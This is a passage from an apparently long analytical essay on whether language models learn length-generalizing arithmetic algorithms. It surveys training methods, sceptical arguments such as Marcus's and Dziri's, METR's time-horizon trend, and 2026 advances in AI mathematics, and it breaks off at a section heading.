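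The paper's title is broader than this result, though. Jelassi and colleagues' models had already learned to multiply five-digit by three-digit numbers from questions and answers alone, using a different format and producing all the digits at once. Bai and colleagues themselves cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%, so the 12-layer model's failure doesn't show that size never helps. They also trained and tested at a single length, so their results don't show whether either repair would work on five-digit numbers.

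### Writing out every step

Other researchers looked for methods that would work for many tasks. Hou and colleagues developed Turing Programs, named after the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Such a machine can run any algorithm, and each step leaves the tape almost unchanged. Hou and colleagues therefore had their model write out the whole procedure as a series of copies of the tape, each with a small edit.

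To multiply 4324 by 135, the model handles one digit of the longer number per line. It first computes 4 × 135 = 540, writes 0 and carries 54. On the next line it copies the rest of the problem and computes 2 × 135 + 54 = 324, so it writes 4 and carries 32. The remaining two digits and the final carry complete the answer, 583740. To make the copying reliable, Hou and colleagues used a positional encoding in which some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens, while the others attend to the whole text without position information.

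Models trained on numbers of up to 50 digits scored about 97% at 100 digits, with either a one-digit or a three-digit multiplier. Since the multiplier never got longer, the calculation on each line stayed the same size. Hou and colleagues also trained models on ten randomly generated Turing machines, and the models predicted the next step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training. But the researchers tested only one step at a time, and they acknowledge that errors might accumulate over a full run. The method is universal in the sense that a person who knows an algorithm can always write it in this form, so the model doesn't have to find the algorithm itself.

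In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) let both factors grow longer. They combined written intermediate steps with position coupling, a method from their earlier work. For 12 × 34, the model first multiplies 12 by each digit of the other factor, writing 48 and 36. It then adds these products one at a time, shifting each one place further left than the one before, so the running total is 48 and then 408. Each token gets three position numbers. One matches digits of the first factor with digits of the partial products, another shows which partial product the token belongs to, and the third gives the token's column in the final sum.

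After training on factors of up to ten digits, the models had a median accuracy of at least 78.55% on every size up to 20 digits by 15. An answer counted as wrong if the working contained any mistake. Without the written steps, none of the encodings Cho and colleagues tried worked even across the full range of lengths used in training.

A similar design let models add longer lists of numbers than they had trained on, which Saxton and colleagues' transformer had failed to do in 2019. Models trained on up to ten numbers of up to ten digits could add 30 numbers of 30 digits, which meant writing 1,023 tokens without a mistake. The best configuration scored at least 90% at every size tested. The written running totals seem essential. When a model without them added 11 numbers, its attention spread over 11 places at once, whereas a model with running totals needs only the next number and the latest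 total at each step.

### Running the same layers more times

Written steps give a transformer more computation for longer problems. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) added this computation inside the network, by applying one block of layers as many times as the problem required. The training data included only the question, the answer and the number of passes, which for addition was the number of digits, with no intermediate steps. Because the same block has to finish a five-digit sum in five passes and a six-digit sum in six, training encourages it to learn a step that it can repeat.

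A looped model trained on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, with the answer in ordinary order and no positional encoding, remained almost perfect on numbers about ten digits longer, where a standard transformer failed. On parity (deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones), it generalized past 40 digits. It also did better than the standard models on multiplication. The number of passes must be supplied during training, but not always at test time, when the model can stop at the pass where it is most confident. The theory behind the method covers only tasks that repeat a single loop.

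Looping alone is not a general repair either. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested models on bracketed expressions such as ((2 + 3) × 4), keeping only the last digit of every result. Looped transformers that had learned expressions nested up to two deep got at most 23% right at a depth of three, where guessing would give 10%. Ito and colleagues' own 924-parameter looped model learned from the same expressions and made no errors at any depth up to 30. It has a built-in mechanism that counts brackets and picks out the innermost ones, and it requires every expression to be fully bracketed. Ito and colleagues say it does not directly handle long addition with carries.

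### Exact learning from recorded steps

By far the longest products came from recurrent networks rather than transformers. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next, to work on a grid of cells. At each step the network reads one cell, writes a symbol in it and moves to another. The training data recorded what a hand-designed program read, wrote and did next as it carried out the school method. The data omitted the program's internal state, such as whether it was carrying a 1, so the network had to infer it.

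Training on 250 such recordings with numbers of up to three digits was enough for decimal addition, and 10,000 recordings with numbers of up to five digits were enough for decimal multiplication. Some of the resulting networks succeeded on the longest numbers tested, which had 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 digits in each factor for multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers made up of nines takes about 15 million steps, and the successful networks got every step right. Whether a run reached these lengths depended on the training schedule, and more training did not always help.

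Papazov and colleagues then extracted explicit step-by-step rules from trained networks and proved that these rules give the right answer for numbers of any length. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them. The proofs extend to the networks only if the networks' internal states stay close enough to the extracted rules. The researchers support this assumption with experiments.

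Papazov and colleagues made Kripke's puzzle concrete by building false rules for binary arithmetic that match the correct procedure on every problem of the training lengths but stop too early on longer ones. The training data could not rule these out. Most of the larger networks, which could have represented the false rules, still learned a rule that kept working up to the longest problems tested. Nobody has yet explained why training favours such a rule.

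The same approach also came closer to a general repair. Papazov and colleagues trained a network with 4,335 parameters on 75 recordings of an interpreter, a program that runs other programs written on the grid. In the recordings, the interpreter ran five small programs on inputs of at most five symbols. The trained network could then run those five programs, and five others that were not in its training data, on inputs of up to 500 symbols.

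### How much the designer supplies

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that multiplication was hard only because researchers wrote it as a line of text. Wei arranged the partial products of two binary numbers in a two-dimensional grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of up to six bits, the network was correct on every product tested, up to 4,096 bits.

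But Wei's grid contains all the partial products before the network starts, so the network doesn't have to find and pair the right digits, which Bai and colleagues' failed models had not learned to do. Transformers trained on the same grid learned to predict single steps perfectly but still failed on longer numbers when they had to run many steps in a row.

The table shows what each method received besides ordinary questions and answers.

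| Method | Largest problems in training | Largest problems reached | What the designer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming (Jelassi and colleagues) | 5 × 3 digits, plus 50 long examples | 35 × 3 digits | Examples of the target length |
| Implicit chain of thought (Bai and colleagues) | 4 × 4 digits | 4 × 4 digits | Written steps, gradually removed |
| Running-sum loss (Bai and colleagues) | 4 × 4 digits | 4 × 4 digits | The correct running sum for every column |
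| Turing Programs (Hou and colleagues) | 50 × 3 digits | 100 × 3 digits | Every written step, and an encoding suited to copying |
| Multi-level position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | 10 × 10 digits | 20 × 15 digits | Every written step, and three position numbers per token |
| Looped transformer (Fan and colleagues) | Binary sums under 20 digits | About 30 digits | The number of passes |
| Exact learning (Papazov and colleagues) | 5 × 5 digits | 1,000 × 1,000 digits | Every read, write and move, and an external grid |
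| Grid of partial products (Wei) | 6 × 6 bits | 4,096 × 4,096 bits | The partial products, the correct next state of the grid, and a network that sees only neighbouring cells |

Giving a model more help did not always let it multiply longer numbers. Cho and colleagues supplied every step and still only extended one factor to twice its training length, while Papazov and colleagues also supplied every step and extended both factors to 200 times theirs. The most likely reason is the amount of input the model has to process at each step. Papazov and colleagues' network processes one cell at a time, so its input at step 15 million is no different from inputs in training. A transformer that writes out its working must keep finding its place in a growing text. The successful methods mostly make each step independent of the length of the problem, and in these experiments a person who already understood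 the task decided how to divide it into steps.

Dismissing a result because someone showed the model the steps would be too strict. Children don't discover long multiplication either, and Papazov and colleagues compare their training data to what a child sees when watching an adult. A better test is whether the model can apply the demonstrated steps to problems much longer than the demonstrations. Their networks pass this test, but Papazov and colleagues acknowledge that a 2017 system by Cai, Shin and Song had already reached 5,000-digit addition, with a proof, after 200 demonstrations of at most three digits. Those demonstrations also marked where each subroutine began and ended.

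According to Papazov and colleagues' comparison, Kaiser and Sutskever's 2015 Neural GPU learned binary multiplication without demonstrations, from questions and answers of up to 20 bits, and was then correct on random numbers of 2,000 bits. But it could fail on specially structured numbers, such as those with long runs of the same digit, even at lengths it had trained on.

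## The sceptical view, that the failures show a missing ability

Some researchers take the failures on longer problems as a sign that language models lack an ability people have: learning a rule and then applying it to cases unlike the ones they learned from. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made this argument about neural networks since the 1990s. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues supplied some of its best-known evidence in 2023. The argument has four premises:

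1. A system that has a rule can apply it to any case. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus writes that an operation over variables "can be freely generalized to any instantiation".
2. Language models can't do this. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, report that training on a task gives near-perfect results on familiar problems "but fails drastically on instances outside of this region".
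3. Their successes therefore come from something other than the rule. "It's mimicking something that it has seen," Dziri says of GPT-3 in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025).
4. Success on familiar problems is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Dziri and colleagues advise taking the strong performance of transformers with "a certain grain of salt".

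### From copying to multiplication

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) first made the case with a task much simpler than addition. He trained small networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 of them learned the task, but one trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, failed on odd ones. Given a string of ones, it copied every digit except the last, which it changed to 0. Adding layers or reordering the examples didn't help. In informal tests with a shorter version of the puzzle, people consistently copied the last digit correctly.

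The cause is backpropagation, the standard training method, which adjusts the connections into each output digit using only that digit's errors. Practice at copying nine digits therefore doesn't teach the network to copy the tenth. Marcus used the term *training space* for the region covered by the features seen in training. He argued that networks of this kind cannot extend such a rule beyond it, however many similar examples they see. A network that had learned to complete "a rose is a rose" for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth.

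Transformers with absolute position labels have much the same fault when a sum gains a column. But the fault depends heavily on how the designer represents the input. Marcus defines the training space in terms of that representation, and his 2001 chapter describes a network that holds a whole number in a single node and can learn to copy any number from very few examples. The chapter therefore rejects the simple claim that such networks "cannot represent rules". Abacus embeddings and position coupling changed the representation in a comparable way for addition. Marcus's proof covers only networks that train each connection independently. Transformers use the same weights at every position, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

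Marcus applied the argument to MathGLM in *Math is hard* (October 2023). The developers of this language model had presented it as able to do arithmetic without a calculator. It had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85.16% of five-digit multiplications right, while two OpenAI models scored below 7%, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew. Marcus concluded that it was "generalizing by similarity", doing best on problems close to its training data, and had never formed an abstract representation of multiplication like the one programmed into a pocket calculator.

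### The experiments in "Faith and Fate"

Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. All three tasks break down into small steps, so the researchers could represent each problem as a graph of which results depend on which others. As the graphs grew, accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, but only 10% of those with four of each.

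To check whether the models lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems of up to 3 × 3 and 4 × 2 digits. The model did almost perfectly on new problems of those sizes, but Quanta Magazine reports that it got only 2% right at 4 × 3 digits. Training it on written steps led to the same kind of failure, as did training it for much longer on the questions and answers, which took 60 passes and cost $50,000. In *Faith and fate*, a summary for the institute's website, Dziri (2023) reports that worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-4 with three-digit numbers, but its accuracy on the most complex problems stayed near zero.

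| Model | Help with the task | Digits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | 3 × 3 | 55% |
| GPT-4 | None | 3 × 3 | 59% |
| GPT-4 | None | 4 × 4 | 4% |
| GPT-4 | Worked examples in the prompt | 3 × 3 | 92% |
| GPT-3 | 1.8 million smaller training problems | 4 × 3 | 2% |

Dziri and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that models match pieces of computation they remember from training. To work out 7 × 49, for example, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then computes 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. A model that had seen 7 × 29 worked out in training would already have seen the first half of this calculation. The researchers counted how often such pieces occurred in the training data, and found them significantly more often for problems the model solved than for those it got wrong. This is a correlation, and problems made of common pieces might also be easier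 for other reasons.

Their other evidence is harder to explain away. When the model was tested on 4 × 2-digit problems, a size new to it, 82.3% of its correct final answers came after working that contained at least one error. The model can't have got those answers by following its written steps faithfully. Models also often got the first and last digits of a product right but the middle digits wrong. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the first is strongly correlated with the factors' first digits, so a model can get both without doing the full calculation.

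The experiments do not settle how general the failure is. Dziri and colleagues chose training sizes to fit their budget and invited groups with more resources to go further. Training on a narrow range of short numbers may also have made failure likely, as it did for addition in Zhou, Alon and colleagues' experiments.

### A bag of heuristics

If models don't use the rule, they must get their right answers some other way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for that other method inside four general-purpose models, including two versions of Llama 3. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer shifted.

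In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern. One neuron, for example, becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Each slightly raises the probability of the right answer, and together they usually make it the most likely output. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a table of memorized sums nor a general algorithm.

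The researchers found support for this account by disabling all the neurons for one pattern. Accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker, so the mistakes didn't come from a shortage of heuristics.

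Nikankin and colleagues' finding is good evidence that a model can succeed at arithmetic without the school method, but only indirect evidence about length. All the numbers and answers were 1,000 or less, and Llama 3 reads each of those as a single token, so the model had no columns to line up. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with one token per digit might work differently, and Cho and colleagues' small addition model does.

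### The objection to the repairs

Sceptics attribute the repaired transformers' success to human insight into addition. These models added numbers several times longer than any in their training data, but the people who repaired them already knew the algorithm. Someone had to know that digits in the same column belong together, or that carries move from right to left, and build this into the model or its data. Sceptics argue that nobody could provide the same help in every domain, and that in many domains nobody knows the rule.

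Bie and colleagues, the Google researchers who found long addition still unreliable in recent general-purpose models, make a similar point. They expect that tools or specific training could fix arithmetic, but doubt that "correcting individual deficiencies as they are discovered" by hand is a viable path to reliable general-purpose systems. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, calls the repairs "patches" and compares them to the changes physicists made to try to save the theory of the aether. Wei's claim that they all stop working at two to three times the training length was out of date, because position coupling and Abacus embeddings had exceeded six times the training length in 2024.

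The objection applies fairly to most of the laboratory repairs. It applies less well to methods that developers use across many tasks, such as training models to write out their reasoning. Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that written steps let transformers solve harder problems in principle, because the steps break one large problem into a series of smaller ones. Ye cautions that the proof doesn't show that real models will learn to solve problems this way. The machine learning researcher Andrew Wilson, responding to the Abacus result in Quanta Magazine, suggested that "basic interventions" might achieve a lot without a new architecture. The objection would also be much weaker if AI systems learned to find such repairs themselves.

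### How well the premises hold up

People who know how to add still make mistakes on long sums, so a system can have a rule and sometimes fail to apply it. Marcus conceded a version of this in 1998, when he noted that computers and humans are both limited by being finite. For instance, a basic eight-digit pocket calculator can't display the answer to the multiplication in his 2023 post, 47323 × 19223 = 909690029.

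Wei holds that any accuracy below 100% proves that a model hasn't learned the rule at all, because a child who understands addition doesn't occasionally get 5 for 2 + 2. But plenty of children who understand column addition make slips in long sums, and Wei's standard would imply that almost nobody can add.

How accuracy falls is more informative than the fact that it falls. If each step independently goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of completing $n$ steps without an error is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With a 1% error rate, that is about 37% after 100 steps. Yann LeCun and Dziri and colleagues have both used this kind of reasoning to argue that transformers face a basic limit, but Dziri and colleagues note that it applies to any good but imperfect solver. A careful person's accuracy would fall in the same way, so a smooth decline of this kind is compatible with knowing the rule.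 Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors in recent models look largely like independent slips.

GPT-3's failure in "Faith and Fate", by contrast, looks too large to come from occasional slips. Going from 3 × 3 to 4 × 3 digits raises the number of single-digit products from nine to 12. If the model had scored 99% on the smaller problems and its only trouble was occasional slips, a third more steps would have lowered its score to about 98.7%, but it scored 2% on the larger problems. The sceptics seem right that this model hadn't learned a general method of multiplication.

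Such a model may still have learned part of the method. Shintani's tiny models failed on a new layout even though their training had covered every column rule. Treating addition as a single ability that a model either has or lacks hides partial knowledge.

A model may also fail a test because of how it was prompted. In a post on a statistics blog, *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, Bob (2023) describes teaching GPT-4 long multiplication as one might teach a person. This worked for three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones. He had planned to say in the title that the model couldn't do four-digit multiplication, but removed this after realising he had shown only that his prompt didn't work.

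The claim that these systems can't go beyond their training range is also too broad. Saxton and colleagues' models could add larger numbers than they had trained on. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that small transformers could handle longer versions of some tasks than they had seen in training, such as counting from one number to another, without the kind of help they needed for addition.

The sceptics' last premise, that success on familiar problems is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, is their strongest. It holds without the others, since the ten training runs by Zhou, Alon and colleagues looked the same on short sums but differed greatly on long ones.

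### The dispute over reasoning in 2026

The same disagreement now centres on reasoning models. When OpenAI's o1 still struggled with large multiplications, the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* presented this as a sign that language models have trouble generalizing to new tasks. Since then, reasoning models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, from July 2026, reports that nobody denies that such models produce significant and accurate results, but that the researchers it interviewed disagree about how they do so.

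Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that writing out a chain of thought improves results, but the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and much of it can be removed. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. "Faith and Fate" similarly reported right answers after faulty working. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching.

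Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that Apple's sceptical 2025 paper "The Illusion of Thinking" was wrong, and that its results came from a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 don't have. All the researchers Quanta Magazine spoke to, including sceptics, accepted that negative findings may not apply to the newest models. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google would rather ask whether a system can "apply an algorithm reliably", whatever one calls it.

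Linzen's question is more useful for forecasting because people can test it. Kambhampati may be right that models rely on approximate retrieval, but if approximate retrieval can solve an open mathematical problem, a forecaster can no longer use a model's reliance on it to predict which unfamiliar problems the model will fail.

### Which forecasts follow

The argument does support a forecast that the system tested will probably do worse on longer or stranger problems than its scores on familiar ones suggest. Nobody should rely on the system for such problems without testing it on them. The forecast was a good one for GPT-4 on multiplication in 2023.

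These experiments don't provide enough evidence to predict that greater scale won't close the gap. Dziri and colleagues varied the amount of training for one model, not its size. The MathGLM results support the prediction a little, since a version with a quarter of the parameters scored 83.45% on five-digit multiplication, less than two points below the larger one. Bie and colleagues found that bigger models were generally better at addition, but thought scaling alone was unlikely to solve the problem because all the models still made many mistakes.

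Mathematical limits on transformers don't settle the matter either. Binghui Peng and colleagues proved that some compositional problems are too large for a transformer of any given size, but Peng adds that a larger model "can solve much harder problems". The proof guarantees that every such model fails at some problem size, but a forecaster needs to know whether that size is four digits or four million.

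The argument allows that a successor could close the gap, and its main proponents don't deny this. Marcus wrote in 1998 that an architecture with built-in symbol manipulation might avoid the limitation, and in 2023 that "some kind of hybrid may well work". Dziri and colleagues suggest adding planning modules. Wei built a different kind of network that repeatedly applies one local rule. After training on 16-digit numbers, it added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. Kambhampati and Mitchell point out that today's best systems often already surround the model with ordinary software that guides and checks its output. So a forecast about "pure" language models may come true without limiting what people can do with the products built around them.

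## The trend view, that each failure is a point on a rising curve

Many forecasters treat a failure at long addition as evidence of how good models were at the time, not of how good they will get. They point out that measured performance has risen steadily over many generations of models, and that models have repeatedly overcome weaknesses that researchers had identified and studied, including some that people had taken for permanent limits. They conclude that the default forecast should be that performance will keep rising, and that anyone who expects it to level off should have a specific reason.

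On this view, the sceptics' complaint about hand-made repairs matters less. A forecaster doesn't need to know what the next repair will be, as long as people keep finding them about as fast as they have so far.

### Addition in GPT-3 and in a much smaller model

The early history of addition in large models seems to fit the trend view. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. It gives the scale at which each appeared, including the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Three entries involve addition.

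| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute | How the model learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | General training, plus a few examples in the prompt |
| Adding and subtracting 4- to 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | General training, plus a few examples in the prompt |
| Adding 8-digit numbers | Google's LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Fine-tuning on sums with a scratchpad |

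GPT-3 needed about 13 times as much compute to gain one or two digits. Anyone who continued that pattern, on the strength of two points, would have expected eight-digit addition to take tens or hundreds of times more compute than the largest GPT-3. The model with the scratchpad used far less:

$$\frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{8.9 \times 10^{19}} \approx 3{,}500$$

The comparison is uneven because GPT-3's compute also went toward everything else it could do, and nobody had trained it specifically to add, whereas researchers fine-tuned the LaMDA model on addition and showed it the steps. GPT-3's threshold is also the size at which accuracy rises well above its starting level, while LaMDA's is the size at which a scratchpad starts to improve results, when addition may still be far from reliable. The scratchpad also shifts some of the computation from training to use, because the model has to write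 more text for every sum.

So the 3,500-fold figure doesn't measure how much compute a scratchpad saves. But even if the true saving were much smaller, a change of method could still move a threshold further than years of scaling. If developers quadrupled training compute every year, a 3,500-fold increase would take about six years. A forecaster who looked only at model size would have been too pessimistic about addition.

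The opposite mistake is to attribute a failure to a model's design when more scale would fix it. In a test called Word in Context, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a model that reads in both directions. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM later beat chance without any such change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. The improvement came between PaLM's 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter versions, so it was probably due to scale.

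Word in Context is good evidence against reading a failure as a fixed limit of the architecture. But Wei and colleagues wrote that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, because scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes before they rose. A trend forecaster who accepts their claim has to stop predicting single abilities from their past scores and look for a smoother curve averaged over many tasks. Researchers dispute how much of these jumps comes from the way they score the answers.

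### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known curve of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the curve "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

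METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR uses self-contained tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Then it runs a model on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. The curve can be written as

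$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $b$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter. With $b = 1$, for example, it is a quarter of $h$.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes in METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that are short for a person can also be hard for a model. A person can add two 100-digit numbers on paper in a few minutes, yet GPT-5 was unreliable at long sums when Bie and colleagues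 let it write only the answer. That result is compatible with METR's because METR gives tools to the models it tests.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* based its estimates on 228 tasks, up from 170. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with faster doubling in recent years. The table shows what each rate would have implied for late 2026, starting from METR's estimate of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025.

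| Period behind the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 90 hours |

So forecasters could agree that the trend would continue and still differ almost fivefold in their forecasts for the next year. Cotra (2026) describes choosing among these rates in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. By early March that looked much too low, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Trend forecasters have also guessed too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen a reasonable case for an eight-hour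 horizon by August 2025, but the actual figure was far lower.

METR published its newest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is close to the middle row of the table and about twice what the long-run trend implied. But METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, so the new figure and the 5.3 hours come from slightly different tests.

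The estimates also become much less certain as models become too capable for the tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to distinguish the strongest models, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, relying on estimates for the others. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR's own account of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

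### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the most striking case of a weakness that became a strength. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that it used to be "strangely hard for LLMs", and that people gloated about it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) begins the story with the multiplication failures in "Faith and Fate". Two years after that paper, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

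To see whether such successes were isolated, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year brought more than four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

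On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each problem took roughly $100 to $1,000 of computation on average. One paper, which cost more, proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Tim Santens had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction", according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

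After these results, no one can argue that a technology which once failed at four-digit multiplication will never do serious mathematics. The results are weaker evidence that progress follows a smooth curve. No earlier year had brought more than four solutions from the top 100, so extending that trend would have predicted only a handful in 2026. In December 2025, traders in the prediction market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 13% chance that it would happen before 2027. Olympiad results were a better warning, but forecasters who relied on them had to assume that success at competitions would carry over to research.

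It is also unclear whether models overcame the original weakness or found a way around it. They prove theorems by reasoning at length in writing, and can check their work with software. A model that proves theorems well may still be unable to write the product of two long numbers directly. This matters little to someone who wants theorems, or who wants a correct product from a model that can run a program. But a forecaster who wants to know whether models have learned to carry out long procedures internally can't infer that from a proof, even of the Riemann hypothesis.

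### Which weaknesses people count

People remember the weaknesses that models overcame, partly because the contrast makes a good story. A fair test of the trend view would follow every weakness named at some date. It could start from 2022, when Wei and colleagues noted dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. They thought these tasks were prime candidates for future progress. The share that later models learned, and how long it took, would be better evidence than any number of selected successes.

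Some recoveries are partly due to how researchers chose the test. TruthfulQA measures whether models answer questions truthfully, and its developers selected questions that GPT-3 answered badly. GPT-3 was therefore bound to score poorly, and other models could look better partly because the questions hadn't been selected for their mistakes. The same can happen when a user posts a model's silliest mistake and checks a year later whether the next model repeats it.

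The mathematics results should also be compared with the number of problems tried. OpenAI's model produced its 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%, and Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI presented only 63% of the 372 as full solutions. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, so the rate evidently depends heavily on which problems are tried. A fixed ranking such as djbinder's partly avoids this difficulty because it includes problems that remained open as well as solved ones. Even so, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls counting solutions from existing lists a crude metric.

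### What the curve depends on

METR's curve covers models that work in very different ways, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models that write long chains of thought and use tools. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to run in METR's newer system, so the long-run trend line combines their old scores with new scores for later models.

Trend forecasters can accept the mixture because they want to know what developers will achieve by any means, including new methods. But such a curve continues only while new methods keep arriving. Each repair for addition had a limit, such as the highest position label an Abacus model had trained on, and someone had to find another repair to get past it. If growth has been faster since 2024 mainly because developers rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, it should slow once that training uses a large share of their compute and can no longer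 expand so quickly.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation. It will have to keep revising the set, since strong models soon complete nearly everything in it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release.

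Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but no unit of AI capability works like this, so a claim that AI is "improving exponentially" depends on the measure. For example, a model that goes from adding three-digit numbers to adding five-digit numbers has gained two digits, but the number of possible sums it can handle has grown 10,000-fold. Lewis's objection still allows forecasts of METR's measure itself, but it means that a straight line on METR's chart doesn't guarantee steady progress in anything else.

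### From marked tasks to other work

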